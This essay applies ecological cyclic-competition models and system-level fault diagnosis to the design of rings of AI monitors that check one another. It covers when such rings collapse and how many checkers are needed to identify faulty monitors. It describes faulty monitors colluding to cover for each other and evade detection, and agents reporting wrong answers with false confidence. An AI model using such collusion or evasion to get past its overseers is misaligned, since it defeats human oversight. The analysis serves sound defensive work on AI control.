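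Cross-links can't reliably preserve all four members of a ring, but they still improve the usual outcome. Knebel and colleagues added one link between A and C and another between B and D. Unless the strengths satisfied an exact condition, one member died out and the other three formed a ring. An operator who started with four monitors would at least end up with three that still checked one another.

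Avelino, de Oliveira and Trintin (2021), in *Impact of parity in rock-paper-scissors type models*, simulated rings of 3 to 12 species on a grid. Each species attacked the next one in the ring, and species that weren't neighbours in the ring attacked each other. They then weakened some species by making them attack less often. If the reduction was large enough, the weak species were on average more common than the strong ones, except in rings of four. This advantage was larger when the number of species was odd, mainly in rings of up to eight. When weak and strong species alternated round a ring of six or eight, the weak ones did badly. So a lax overseer may also benefit from its laxity in rings of more than three, and an odd number of members may increase the benefit.

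### Contests that a third member changes

In all of these models, the result of a contest depends only on the two members involved. In ecology, a *higher-order interaction* occurs when the presence of a third species changes how two others affect each other. Grilli and colleagues found in 2017 that such interactions favour coexistence in models that generalise rock-paper-scissors, according to *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (Pérez-Reche, 2026).

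To see how this can happen, suppose a company with three monitors in a ring draws three copies at random. Two of them compete, the winner competes with the third, and a copy of the final winner replaces a monitor chosen at random from the whole population. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the shares, their product changes as follows:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(abc) = \tfrac12\left[(a-b)^2+(b-c)^2+(c-a)^2\right]$$

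The right-hand side is positive unless the shares are equal, so the product rises until every member has a third. With contests between two copies, the same procedure would leave the product unchanged, and the shares would cycle forever. The difference comes from groups such as one C and two As. The single C always beats both copies of A, but if only two of the three competed, C would be left out a third of the time. A member outnumbered by the one it beats therefore gains more from contests of three.

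Other kinds of three-way effect do the opposite. *Spatial Dynamics of Higher Order Rock-Paper-Scissors and Generalisations* (Griffin, Feng and Wu, 2023) adds three-way payoffs to the zero-sum game. One coefficient sets how much a copy gains from meeting two copies that it beats, and another sets how much it loses from meeting two that beat it. The equal balance is stable if the gain coefficient is larger and unstable if the loss coefficient is larger. If they are equal, the shares circle as in the ordinary game. The contest of three is an example of the stable case.

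In larger communities, the results also depend on how the model measures abundance. Pérez-Reche reports that Gibbs and colleagues drew three-way effects at random and found that fewer species coexisted when those effects varied more. They attributed the disagreement with some earlier work to that work's assumption that abundances add up to one. Under that assumption, each species' share is small when there are many species, and a product of several shares is smaller still, so three-way effects weaken as the number of species rises. A company with a fixed number of seats meets that assumption, but with only three or four kinds of monitor, the effects would not weaken much.

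Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating biodiversity through higher-order interactions and intraspecific competition in rock-paper-scissors dynamics*, modelled species in which the amount of food around two individuals of the same species changes how often one eliminates the other. At the strongest setting, plentiful food cuts the rate from 0.1 to about 0.04. When individuals competed only with their neighbours on a grid, the species formed more compact patterns as this influence became stronger, but they also began to die out at lower rates of movement. One likely reason is that a common species limited its own numbers less.

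### Choosing a size and adding cross-checks

Nobody appears to have tested any of these effects on AI overseers, so the advice that follows is inference from the models. It also applies only to a replacement ring, because no alliance can take over the seats of a fixed ring.

An operator who can choose the size should probably choose three. A ring of three tolerates the strongest competition in the May-Leonard model and needs no tuning in the zero-sum game. Five is reasonable if a winner takes the loser's seat at once, but less so if the operator retires the loser and fills the seat later. Four is the size to avoid, so an operator with four good monitors might do better to keep one in reserve.

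Before adding a cross-check, the operator should count the members in each loop it would close. In a ring of five, a member could safely check the one two places behind it, but not necessarily the one two places ahead. The count matters only if the check's result moves seats. A cross-check that only produces a report for a person to read adds no link in these models, so the operator could add as many as the budget allows.

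The contest of three might be the simplest safeguard, because it changes how the company compares its monitors without changing the rewards. But it requires a real cycle. If A beats both B and C, A wins every group of three that includes it, and the company ends up with only A sooner than it would by comparing two at a time.

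## What do local contact and mobility do to a ring?

Most of the calculations so far assume a well-mixed population, in which any monitor may meet any other. In a company with many separate customers, a monitor might check only the few monitors that run beside it. Ecologists have studied this difference closely because plants, corals and bacteria on a surface compete mainly with their neighbours. Local contact can keep every member of a ring alive under rules that would leave a single winner in a well-mixed population, but too much movement removes this protection.

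### Three strains on a plate and in a flask

In 2002, biologists at Stanford and Yale published the best-known experiment on this effect, using three strains of *E. coli*. One strain makes a toxin, one is sensitive to the toxin and one is resistant. Stanford University's *'Rock-paper-scissors' preserves biodiversity in bacterial neighborhoods* describes how they form a ring:

- The producer kills the sensitive strain.
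- The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one. The toxin enters a cell through a surface molecule that also takes in nutrients, and the resistant strain has a mutated version that lets in less of both.
- The resistant strain outgrows the producer, which has to carry the genetic machinery for the toxin.

The biologists grew the three strains together for a week, about 66 generations, in three settings with three replicates each. On the *static plate*, they set out droplets of the strains on agar. Every day they pressed the plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which moved the bacteria to new food but kept them in the same positions. For the *mixed plate*, they did the same but pressed the plate onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the positions. In the *flask*, they shook the bacteria in liquid.

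All three strains persisted on the static plate. In the flask, the sensitive strain became undetectable after about a day and the producer after about five days, which left only the resistant strain. The mixed plate gave almost the same result. The two kinds of plate differed only in the mixing, so mixing must have caused the loss of two strains, rather than some other difference between agar and liquid.

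In the flask, the toxin reaches sensitive cells everywhere, so the sensitive strain disappears all at once. Nothing then holds back the resistant strain, which outgrows the producer. On the static plate, the strains form patches that displace one another in turn. Producers kill the sensitive cells beside them and spread into the space, but their larger patch then has a longer border with the resistant strain, which spreads into it. Sensitive cells survive where no producer is near and spread into the resistant patches. Different parts of the plate are at different stages of this cycle, so a strain that is shrinking in one place is growing in another.

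Brendan Bohannan, one of the biologists, said a weak competitor on a plate "essentially has a refuge from its competitors". *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial communities, adds that the toxin producer also benefits from staying put. On a plate, it takes over the ground its toxin clears, whereas in a flask the other strains share the benefit.

However, the biologists stopped the experiment after only a week because many sensitive cells had mutated into resistant ones. The experiment therefore shows that mixing speeds up the collapse, but not that the static plate would have kept all three strains for good. In Liao and colleagues' longer experiment, one strain usually took over, even though those bacteria also fought only their neighbours.

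### Spiral waves and the critical mobility

Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2008), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, modelled the range of cases between the static plate and the flask. Their model is a square grid of $N$ sites, each of which is empty or holds one individual of A, B or C. Three things can happen between neighbouring sites:

1. A kills B, B kills C or C kills A, which leaves an empty site.
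2. An individual reproduces into an empty site.
3. An individual changes places with its neighbour, or moves to an empty site, at an exchange rate $e$.

This is a spatial version of the May-Leonard model, so without local contact the ring would head for near-takeovers.

Mobility is defined as

$$M = \frac{2e}{N}$$

and is proportional to the fraction of the whole grid that one individual explores per unit of time. When mobility is low, all three members survive and arrange themselves in rotating spirals. Each arm of a spiral is a band of one member, which advances into the member it beats while the member that beats it advances from behind.

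The size of the spirals grows with the square root of mobility, so quadrupling the mobility doubles their size. This is because an individual that moves at random needs four times as many steps to get twice as far, and a band can spread only until the next band catches up with it. At a critical mobility, the spirals become too large for the grid. The whole grid then goes through the cycle together, no part of it is a refuge, and two of the members die out.

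When killing and reproduction both happen at a rate of 1, the critical mobility is about $4.5 \times 10^{-4}$, give or take 10 per cent, so the ring is in danger once an individual explores more than about 0.045 per cent of the grid in one unit of time. Rearranging the formula gives the critical exchange rate for each grid size, $e = MN/2$.

| Number of sites | Critical exchange rate |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0.09 |
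| 1,000 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 |
| 40,000 | 9 |

How much mobility a ring can survive depends on the size of the grid. With 40,000 sites, the ring survives if neighbours exchange places up to nine times as often as one kills the other, but with 400 sites the limit is about one exchange for every eleven killings. At an exchange rate of 1, the ring therefore survives on the large grid but collapses on the small one. *Investigating Mobility in Spatial Biodiversity Models through Recurrence Quantification Analysis* (2025) also treats the threshold as dependent on grid size.

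The threshold is also less sharp on small grids. Reichenbach and colleagues ran between 500 and 2,000 simulations for grids from 20 by 20 sites to 200 by 200, and counted how often two members had died out after $N$ units of time. The proportion jumped from nearly none to nearly all around the critical mobility on the largest grid, but rose gradually on the smallest, where some rings collapsed below the threshold and others survived above it. In *Rock-scissors-paper game on regular small-world networks*, Szabó, Szolnoki and Izsák had each winner take the loser's site at once, and found that grids less than ten sites wide always ended up with one member, even if nobody moved.

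Reichenbach and colleagues estimated the threshold for real bacteria. For *E. coli* going through ten generations a day in a dish 10 centimetres wide, the critical mobility is about 500 square micrometres per second. The mobility of *E. coli* can exceed 1,000 in very soft agar, but is considerably lower in firmer agar. They therefore predicted that all three strains would survive on firm agar and only one on very soft agar, and proposed an experiment to test this.

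Szolnoki and colleagues report that a ring can tolerate more mobility when its members kill one another faster, because the spirals shrink. They also describe rings of four in which the cycle continues at low mobility, but two members that don't harm each other take over together at high mobility. Mobility therefore makes the alliances described in the previous section more likely.

### Migration between mice

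An experiment with bacteria in mice supports a weaker conclusion than the one Szolnoki and colleagues draw from it. They cite it as evidence that mobility alone is enough to preserve all three strains, because the bacteria could migrate between mice. Read that way, the experiment seems to contradict the model.

Two biologists at Yale put mice in cages of three and gave each of the three a different strain: producer, sensitive or resistant. In an experiment with 36 mice and one type of toxin, they sampled the droppings twice a week for 12 weeks. Each mouse nearly always had one dominant strain at a time, but the dominant strain changed around a hundred times across all the mice, mostly in the order expected from the ring. Strains that had vanished from a cage sometimes came back, perhaps from the bedding or from undetected survivors inside a mouse.

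Even so, the producer had disappeared from ten of the twelve cages by week 7. Some cages ended up with the sensitive strain and others with the resistant one. In a second experiment, with another toxin, the resistant strain eventually dominated every mouse. Diversity disappeared fastest within single mice, more slowly within cages and most slowly across all the cages combined.

On its own, each strain lived stably in its mouse for more than four weeks, so three mice in separate cages would have kept all three strains without any competition between them. Migration therefore did not save a ring that would otherwise have collapsed. Contact between the mice started the cycle, and having several separate cages delayed its end. The three mice also gave the ring far fewer places to move around in than the 31 droplets on each of the plates.

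### When the damage travels further than the members

In the flask experiment, both the bacteria and their toxin moved. Later experiments kept the bacteria mostly in place and showed that a toxin can break the ring just by spreading too far.

Weber, Poxleitner and colleagues (2014), in *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions*, put a droplet containing a producer, a sensitive and a resistant strain on fresh agar and let the colony grow outwards for 48 hours. They counted a strain as a survivor if it held at least one stretch of the colony's edge. When the three started in equal amounts, the sensitive strain died out and the other two shared the edge. The strains formed a competitive ring and grew on a surface, but the toxin reached about 125 micrometres, far beyond neighbouring cells. The resistant strain did well because the producer removed the sensitive strain,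 which would have outgrown the resistant strain if only those two had competed.

All three strains reached the edge when the producer started at a tenth of the amount of each of the others. Even then, only 24 per cent of the simulated colonies kept all three, and Weber and colleagues expected the sensitive strain to win in the end. In their simulations, the best starting amount of the producer was proportional to

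$$\frac{1}{\lambda^{2.46}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the toxin's range. Halving the range allows about five and a half times as much of the producer. With a range of 50 micrometres instead of 125, the three strains could have started in equal amounts. The simulations also kept all three in some cases where they did not form a ring, for example when the producer grew fastest but started in small numbers.

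In *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* (2023), Kuhn, Junier and colleagues grew a similar trio for two weeks in small bioreactors, with three growth media and two flow rates. The strains' measured growth and toxin production met the conditions for a ring in every medium, but no clear cycle appeared and the strains did not settle into long-term coexistence. In the medium richest in amino acids, the toxin producer made up more than 80 per cent of the bacteria after the first day. In the poorest, it never exceeded 10 per cent.

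Their simulations suggest that the toxin spread too fast for cycles to form. When it reached the whole grid at once, it killed sensitive cells at random, and the resistant strain gained as much from the empty space as the producer did. When it hardly spread at all, the producer couldn't clear enough space to grow. The three strains coexisted only when the toxin spread at an intermediate rate. So local contact protects a ring only if the harm members do to one another also stays fairly local.

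### Links between distant places

A network can also have mostly local contacts and a few long-range ones. Szabó and colleagues started from a square grid in which every site has four neighbours, and replaced some of the links with links to random sites. The new links were permanent in one version and temporary in the other, where each contest had a small chance of taking place with a random distant site instead of a neighbour. A winner took the loser's site at once.

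Without long-range links, the three members take turns at every site, but the sites are not synchronized, and each member keeps about a third of the grid. Long-range links synchronize distant sites, so each member's share of the whole population begins to rise and fall.

| Type of long-range link | Share of links at which swings begin | Share at which one member takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 6.7% | Never |
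| Temporary | 2% | 17% |

Temporary links are more dangerous than permanent ones because over time they connect every site with every other, while a permanent link always joins the same two sites. In simulations by Szabó and colleagues, temporary links caused swings at a lower share than permanent ones did. Szolnoki and colleagues write in their review that temporary links replace the swings with a steady state, but the work they cite for this concerns one-way links.

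In this model, partial mixing can be worse for a ring than complete mixing. If every contest is with a random site, the population is well-mixed, and its shares follow the closed paths of the zero-sum game. In a large enough population, complete mixing would therefore sustain a ring that collapses when 20 per cent of contests are long-range and the rest are local. An operator who gradually opened up a set of isolated deployments could make matters worse before they got better, although a real population is finite and chance would eventually end the well-mixed ring too.

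Permanent long-range links avoid a takeover by one member only if each site has few neighbours. Szolnoki and Szabó, in *Phase transitions for rock-scissors-paper game on different networks*, found that with six neighbours per site, one member took over once these links made up about 40 per cent of the total. The share of long-range links at which swings begin depends mainly on the shape of the original grid: 21 per cent for a long ladder, about 7 per cent for flat grids and 1 per cent for a cube. Most sites on a ladder are many steps apart, so synchronising them takes more long-range links.

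### Losers that drop the winner

Unlike all these models, the one in *Opinion formation and cyclic dominance in adaptive networks* (Demirel, Prizak and colleagues, 2010) lets the loser of a contest change its contacts. With probability $p$, the loser cuts its link to the winner and links to a random individual of its own kind. Otherwise, it switches to the winner's kind. Simulations of a million individuals, with four links each on average, produced four outcomes.

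| Chance that the loser cuts the link | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Each member keeps about a third |
| 0.3 | Regular swings |
| 0.4 | Growing swings, until one member has everything |
| 0.8 | The network splits into separate groups, each with one kind of member |

The third outcome is surprising, because a population consisting almost entirely of one member can be invaded at that value of $p$. Suppose nearly everyone belongs to A and a few individuals belong to C, which beats A. In each contest between an A and a C, the A cuts the link with probability $p$ or becomes a C with probability $1-p$. In a random network with an average of four links each, the new C has about four other links to copies of A. Each contest therefore leads to an average of $4(1-p)$ new contests, and C spreads if this number is more than 1, or equivalently if $p$ is below 0.75.

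At 0.4, C can displace A, B can displace C and A can displace B. The swings grow until one wipes out the member that would have invaded next, as near-takeovers do in a finite May-Leonard population. Above about 0.75, the losers cut their links faster than the winners can spread. All three members survive, but in separate groups with no links between them.

The outcome depends on the details of the rule. In *Adaptive cyclically dominating game on co-evolving networks* (2016), individuals also cut their links to opponents that beat them, but the simulations gave only two outcomes. Either individuals kept rewiring and changing kind, or all activity stopped.

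The split network is perhaps the worst of these results for oversight, although it would count as coexistence. For example, customers might be allowed to choose a different checker if their monitor keeps receiving flags. If most of them chose a checker of the same kind as their monitor, all three developers would keep their share of the market, but A would check only A, B only B and C only C.

### Neutral members at high mobility

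There is at least one way for a ring to survive high mobility. Lu, She and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral species facilitate coexistence among cyclically competing species under birth and death*, added a fourth species, D, which takes up space but neither kills the others nor falls prey to them. All four species also die naturally. The rate at which A kills B, or B kills C, or C kills A, depends on the fraction $\rho$ of the neighbourhood that belongs to D:

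$$p = \exp(K\rho)$$

Neutral neighbours slow the contest down if $K$ is negative and speed it up if $K$ is positive. With $K = -3$ and half the neighbourhood neutral, killings happen at about 22 per cent of the normal rate.

Lu and colleagues found that none of the competing species died out at a mobility of 0.01, at any value of $K$ they tried. That mobility is more than twenty times the critical value in Reichenbach and colleagues' model. The risk of extinction was highest at intermediate mobility and strongly negative $K$. When $K$ was −3, the chance of an extinction rose to 49 per cent and then fell as mobility increased. When $K$ was −5, an extinction was certain over part of the mobility range.

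For $K$ above −1, the ring survived at every mobility. It survived even at $K = 0$, where neutral neighbours don't affect the contest, so a slower contest can't fully explain its survival. Natural deaths and the space that D occupies must also contribute. By contrast, Du and colleagues found that high mobility always left a single species in their model, which has no neutral species.

This protection can leave A, B and C with small shares of the grid, and it doesn't always work. When $K$ was clearly negative, D took up most of the grid. When Lu and colleagues made the competing species reproduce six times as fast and D four times as fast, with normal death rates for all, D became scarce and high mobility again caused extinctions. Halving D's death rate made it more common, and the risk of extinction then peaked at a mobility of about 0.001 and fell at higher mobility. A company could imitate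 D by reserving some seats for a monitor that takes no part in the contest, but it would have to keep that monitor from becoming dominant.

### Deployments as places

Applying the models to AI overseers is an analogy. Any two copies of a program can interact, so software has separate locations only if somebody sets them up, for example by having each hospital or bank run its own monitors and decide which ones to keep. With that setup, the main features of the models have the following counterparts.

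| In the models | Among AI overseers |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring sites | Monitors in the same deployment, or in two linked ones, that check each other |
| Changing places | Moving running copies between deployments |
| Temporary long-range link | Filling a seat with the winner of a contest in a distant deployment |
| Permanent long-range link | A lasting arrangement by which two distant deployments check each other |
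| Toxin with a long range | A flag in one deployment that gets copies retired in many others |
| Cutting the link to the winner | Dropping a checker after it raises a flag |

Szolnoki and colleagues describe models in which each site holds a well-mixed population and individuals migrate to neighbouring sites. These models fit this arrangement better than a grid of single individuals does. They also produce spirals, so the protection doesn't depend on having only one monitor in each place.

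Ordinary business practice works against this. A company that finds that A does better than B will usually want A everywhere, and it can replace every copy of B within hours, which no bacterium can do. The ring then collapses in a single step, without spirals or swings, because C never has time to take advantage of A's success.

A shared update can repair one member or replace it with another. If a developer repairs a fault in A and sends the repair to every copy of A, the repair itself doesn't change any member's share, and the company has no reason to delay it. But the repair may also change how strongly A competes in every deployment on the same day. If such updates are frequent, they could synchronize separate deployments, as long-range links do in the simulations, and a member that is losing in some deployments would then have no others in which to survive. Replacing B with A in every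 deployment removes B even from the places where it would have survived.

Suppose a company arranges 1,000 monitors in a grid. Each pair of neighbours of different kinds competes once a week, and the company removes the loser and fills empty places at a similar rate. The critical exchange rate for 1,000 sites is about 0.23 per week, so each pair of neighbours could swap places about once a month before the ring was in danger. The threshold is not sharp at this size, so a careful operator would move monitors much less often. In the model, individuals also move only one site at a time. A scheme that sends monitors to random deployments mixes the population far more quickly, so once a month would be much too often.

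Low mobility creates patches of the same kind, which keep A, B and C from dying out but also reduce the number of checks between them. A square patch of A that is ten monitors wide has 100 monitors with four neighbours each, or 400 contacts, and only 40 of these cross the edge of the patch. The other nine in ten are between two copies of A, which may well miss the same faults. In a well-mixed population with equal shares of A, B and C, only one contact in three would be between copies of the same kind.

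The same trade-off appears within each deployment. Almost every mouse carried mainly one strain at any given time, even though all three strains survived in the colony. Similarly, a company might have three healthy kinds of monitor but only one of them at a given hospital. The other two would do little for that hospital's patients unless they checked its monitor from outside.

### Rotating the checks but not the seats

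Rotation may help detection even where it harms coexistence. If B always checks the same copy of C and can't recognise a certain fault, that fault can remain hidden indefinitely, whereas a different checker might find it. Frequent rotation would therefore suit an operator who wants to find faults, but not one who wants to keep all three members.

The two aims conflict only if a checker has to change seats to change what it checks. A company could have a monitor in one deployment read a sample of verdicts from a second deployment this month and from a third the next, while every copy keeps its own seat. The model's exchange rate would then be zero, even though each monitor meets many different checkers over a year.

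The company would still have to decide what happens after a visiting checker raises a flag. If a copy of the visitor takes the vacant seat, the visit acts as a temporary long-range link. In Szabó and colleagues' grid, one member took over when such links decided more than 17 per cent of contests. If the flag automatically retires all similar copies in other deployments, it acts like a long-range toxin. The ring would be safer if the company sent the flag to a person, repaired or retired only the copies that have the fault, and filled any empty seat from the kinds of monitor already running in that deployment. When the fault is serious and every copy has it, the company should retire them all and accept the damage to the ring.

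## Can a closed ring of checks find the member that is at fault?

In a fixed ring, no member can remove another, and a person decides what to repair after one member flags another. If C flags D, that person has to work out from the pattern of all the reports whether D is faulty or C raised a false alarm.

Computer engineers faced this problem in the 1960s, when they expected the next machines to consist of chips able to test one another. *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966) models a system of units that each test some of the others. A sound unit always reports correctly on the units it tests, while a faulty unit may report anything, including the truth. Someone outside the system reads all the reports and knows only that at most $t$ units are faulty.

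### One fault or two in a ring of five

Suppose A checks B, B checks C, C checks D, D checks E and E checks A. Each monitor either clears or flags the one it checks.

If only D is faulty, A clears B, B clears C, C flags D and E clears A. D's report on E could be anything. A reader who knows that at most one monitor is faulty can identify D from these reports. C's flag means that C or D is faulty. If C were faulty, B would be faulty too, because B cleared C. That would make two faulty monitors, so the faulty one must be D.

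Now suppose E is faulty as well.

| Check | Only D is faulty | D and E are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| A on B | Clears | Clears |
| B on C | Clears | Clears |
| C on D | Flags | Flags |
| D on E | Clears or flags | Clears, wrongly |
| E on A | Clears | Clears, correctly |

D covers for E, and E avoids attention by reporting correctly on A. The two columns can then be identical, so the reader can't tell that E is faulty. Adding more monitors to the ring doesn't help, because still only D checks E.

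### What it takes to identify every fault

Preparata and colleagues proved that a system can identify up to $t$ faulty units at once only if it meets two conditions:

- It has at least $2t+1$ units.
- At least $t$ other units test each unit.

With fewer units, half of them could be faulty. Each half could clear its own members and flag the other's, and the reader couldn't tell which half to believe. With fewer testers, a unit's testers could all be faulty, leaving no reliable report on it. Each member of a ring has only one tester, so a ring is guaranteed to identify at most one faulty member, however large it is.

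Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, proved that these conditions are also sufficient if no two units test each other. That is true of any ring of three or more units, so if only one unit is faulty, the test results always identify it.

When monitors test each other, their results can fail to show which ones are faulty. Suppose there are five monitors, two may be faulty, and each has two testers, but E tests nobody. A and B could clear each other and flag C and D, while C and D clear each other and flag A and B. Either pair could be the faulty one. This arrangement needs mutual tests, because A, B, C and D need eight tests between them and form only six pairs. Without mutual tests, at least two of the eight would have to come from E, which is sound in both cases, so its results would show which pair is faulty.

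*The g-good neighbor conditional diagnosability of locally exchanged twisted cubes* (2018) gives a condition, due to Dahbura and Masson, for identifying the faulty units in any arrangement. For any two possible sets of faulty units, some unit outside both sets must test a unit that belongs to only one of them. The ring of five fails this condition because the sets {D} and {D, E} differ only in E, and the only monitor that tests E is D, which belongs to both sets.

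### Adding more checks

If each of the five monitors checks the next two instead of one, C checks D and E and flags both. These ten checks are enough to identify any two faulty monitors. Preparata and colleagues proved that the same design works for any $t$ in a system of $2t+1$ units, with each unit testing the next $t$. In a replacement ring, extra links can change which members survive, but in a fixed ring they only add evidence.

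The number of checks needed rises quickly in large systems. Identifying up to 100 faulty monitors among 1,000 requires at least 100 checkers for each monitor, or at least 100,000 checks in total.

An operator who can accept a few unclassified monitors needs far fewer checks. Alon, Mossel and Pemantle (2015) proved in *Corruption Detection on Networks* that checks can be used to classify all but a small fraction of the monitors if sound monitors outnumber faulty ones and, roughly, no large group is connected to the rest by only a few links. The number of checks per monitor depends on how small that fraction has to be, but not on the size of the network.

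The method is simple when a clear majority of the monitors are sound and neighbours check each other. Two monitors that clear each other must be both sound or both faulty, since a sound one would have flagged a faulty one. Whoever reads the reports joins all such pairs into groups. In a well-spread network, one group will contain more than half the monitors, so its members must be sound, and their reports classify nearly all the others.

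A ring is about the least well-spread network possible, because removing a few members cuts it into pieces. Alon and colleagues use this to prove that a small faulty minority can make it impossible to identify any sound member with certainty. If every tenth monitor in a ring of 100 is faulty, the rest form ten blocks of nine. Suppose one whole block is faulty too, but its members clear one another and flag the faulty monitor at the end of the block, just as sound ones would. The reports look the same whichever block is faulty, so 19 faulty monitors are enough to prevent the reader from naming a single one that is certainly sound. In a ring of 40,000, fewer than 1 per cent of the monitors would need to be faulty.

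### Repairing one monitor at a time

A ring does better if the reader can repair monitors in turn, because the reader then has to identify only one fault per round. In the ring of five with at most two faults, suppose A clears B, B clears C and C flags D. If D were sound, C, B and A would all be faulty, which is more than the two allowed. D must therefore be faulty, and the reader can repair it without knowing anything about E. In the next round, D reports correctly and flags E.

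Preparata and colleagues worked out how large a ring has to be for this to succeed. For an even number of faults, the smallest size is

$$n = \left(\frac{t}{2}+1\right)^2 + 1$$

and a similar formula covers odd numbers.

| Most faults | Smallest ring | Smallest system of any design |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 13 | 11 |
| 6 | 17 | 13 |
| 7 | 21 | 15 |

By these formulas, a ring of 100 can tolerate up to 17 faults and a ring of 1,000 up to 61. This limit grows with the square root of the ring's size, so larger rings tolerate a smaller proportion of faults.

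A few extra checks on one member remove most of this disadvantage. Suppose a company has thirteen monitors in a ring, and up to six may be faulty. Ten more monitors check one member, A, in addition to its usual checker in the ring, so A has eleven checkers.

- If more than six flag A, it is faulty, because six faulty monitors couldn't produce that many false flags.
- If fewer than six flag A, it is sound. At least six have cleared it, and if A were faulty, all of them would be faulty too, which makes seven.
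- If exactly six flag A, then A and its checkers include six faulty monitors whether A is sound or not. The one monitor outside this group must be sound.

The reader then either knows that A is faulty or has a sound monitor from which to follow the ring to the first flag. This design takes 23 checks a round, compared with 78 to identify six faults at once.

In a ring, it is also easy to find the smallest set of faults that fits the reports. Maheshwari and Hakimi showed that for networks in general this is as hard as the travelling salesman problem, but *On the Computational Complexity of System Diagnosis* (Fujiwara and Kinoshita, 1978) gives a quick method for rings. A run of consecutive flags needs at least half as many faults as it has flags, rounded up. The smallest set can still be wrong, as it would be for D and E.

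All of this requires repairs to work and nothing else to break in the meantime. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) proposes restoring a compromised component from a trusted image. That would repair a monitor that an intruder had altered, but if the fault is in the model's original weights, the restored copy will have it too.

### Agreement without an outside reader

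The model assumes that a trustworthy reader receives every report. Thulasiraman and Su's survey *Diagnosis in a Network of Processors* notes that most methods of this kind run on a single, highly reliable supervisor. A ring that depends on such a supervisor isn't really closed, since the supervisor is still above it.

If the monitors must decide something together, a faulty one can send different messages to different members. Suppose A tells B to approve a payment and tells C to block it, and B passes on to C what it received. C can't tell whether A sent conflicting messages or B altered the one it received. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved that tolerating $f$ faults of this kind generally requires at least $3f+1$ parties. The result is best known from Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which generals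 who communicate by messenger can agree on a plan only if more than two thirds of them are loyal.

With digital signatures, $2f+1$ parties are enough, because B can show C exactly what A signed. An outside reader has a similar effect in the testing model, because each faulty unit gives one report that it can't later change for someone else.

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* applies the same thresholds to monitors that approve an AI agent's actions. More than $2f$ monitors are enough for a factual check, such as whether a payee matches the order. A check needs more than $3f$ monitors if sound monitors may legitimately disagree, or if the agent can show different monitors different versions of the action. One sound monitor is enough if its verdict comes with evidence that anyone can verify.

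| Task | Monitors needed for $f$ faults | For one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a verdict that anyone can verify | $f+1$ | 2 |
| Let an outside reader identify the faulty monitors | $2f+1$, with $f$ checkers each | 3 |
| Agree among themselves, with signed messages | $2f+1$ | 3 |
| Agree among themselves, with unsigned messages | $3f+1$ | 4 |

Preventing a harm can also take fewer monitors than finding a culprit. In Mohsen and Naumov's scheme, $k+1$ agents that can each avert the harm defend against $k$ colluding rogues, because at least one of the agents is not a rogue.

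Thulasiraman and Su also describe networks that rearrange their own tests. When a unit finds its neighbour faulty, the sound units change who tests whom so that the ring leaves out the faulty one. In the ring of five, C would find D and then E faulty and go on to test A, so the sound monitors A, B and C would form a smaller ring. This works for any number of faults if sound units never make testing mistakes. But D and E could form their own ring and report each other as sound. An outsider who sees both rings would need some other way to decide which to believe, although each sound monitor can rely on its own tests.

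### Trials with language models

Nobody seems to have applied Preparata and colleagues' model to AI overseers. The closest experiments apply the theory of agreement to language models that answer questions together.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of seven agents could give the right answer with six faulty members, far beyond the classical limit. In one version, each agent stated its confidence and the group favoured confident answers. With six faulty agents, these groups were right in at least 90 per cent of rounds on mathematics questions but only 20 to 40 per cent on safety questions. Another version estimated confidence from the models' internal activity, and its groups were right every time.

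However, the faulty agents were weaker models, not malicious ones. Zheng and colleagues used ten questions per task, which they chose because strong models tended to get them right and weak models didn't. The results therefore show that a group can discount members that are incompetent and unsure, which is much easier than withstanding members that report whatever does the most harm.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the version based on stated confidence with four strong agents, two weak ones and one that gave wrong answers and always claimed full confidence. On 30 common-sense questions, with all the agents connected, average accuracy fell from 69 to 14 per cent after they exchanged answers. In Lee and colleagues' method, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself and discards up to three that score lower than its own. Accuracy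 stayed at about 70 per cent with this method.

Their guarantee requires more links than a ring has. To tolerate one bad neighbour, at least one of any two separate groups of agents must contain an agent with two neighbours outside its own group. A ring of four or more agents fails this condition, even with two-way links, because if the two groups are adjacent pairs, each agent has only one neighbour outside its pair.

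### Where AI overseers don't fit the model

Even sound language models make mistakes. Suppose a sound monitor misjudges its neighbour 5 per cent of the time. In a ring of five with one faulty member, the chance that at least one of the four sound monitors reports wrongly is 19 per cent. In a ring of 100 with one faulty member, it is more than 99 per cent. One false flag in a healthy ring of five looks the same as a real fault, so the company would repair a sound monitor. If D wrongly clears a faulty E, and E clears A, the reader sees no flags.

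Repeating each check can help. If each monitor checked its neighbour three times and reported the majority result, and its errors were independent, the 5 per cent error rate would fall to 0.7 per cent. The chance of a wrong report in the ring of five would then be 3 per cent. According to Thulasiraman and Su's survey, even if each unit in a network of $n$ units has a fixed number of testers, repeating each test slightly more than $\log n$ times makes the probability of classifying every unit correctly approach one as the network grows. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) also cites work in which sound units can make testing mistakes. But repetition does not help if a monitor makes the same mistake every time, as it may when it shares a blind spot with the monitor it checks.

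The theory also assumes that every unit is either sound or faulty. Monitors that miss 4 per cent and 6 per cent of bad payments differ only in degree, so the company has to choose the miss rate above which a monitor counts as faulty. Two competent checkers may disagree about a monitor close to that limit, and the person reading their results would treat the disagreement as a sign that one of the checkers is faulty.

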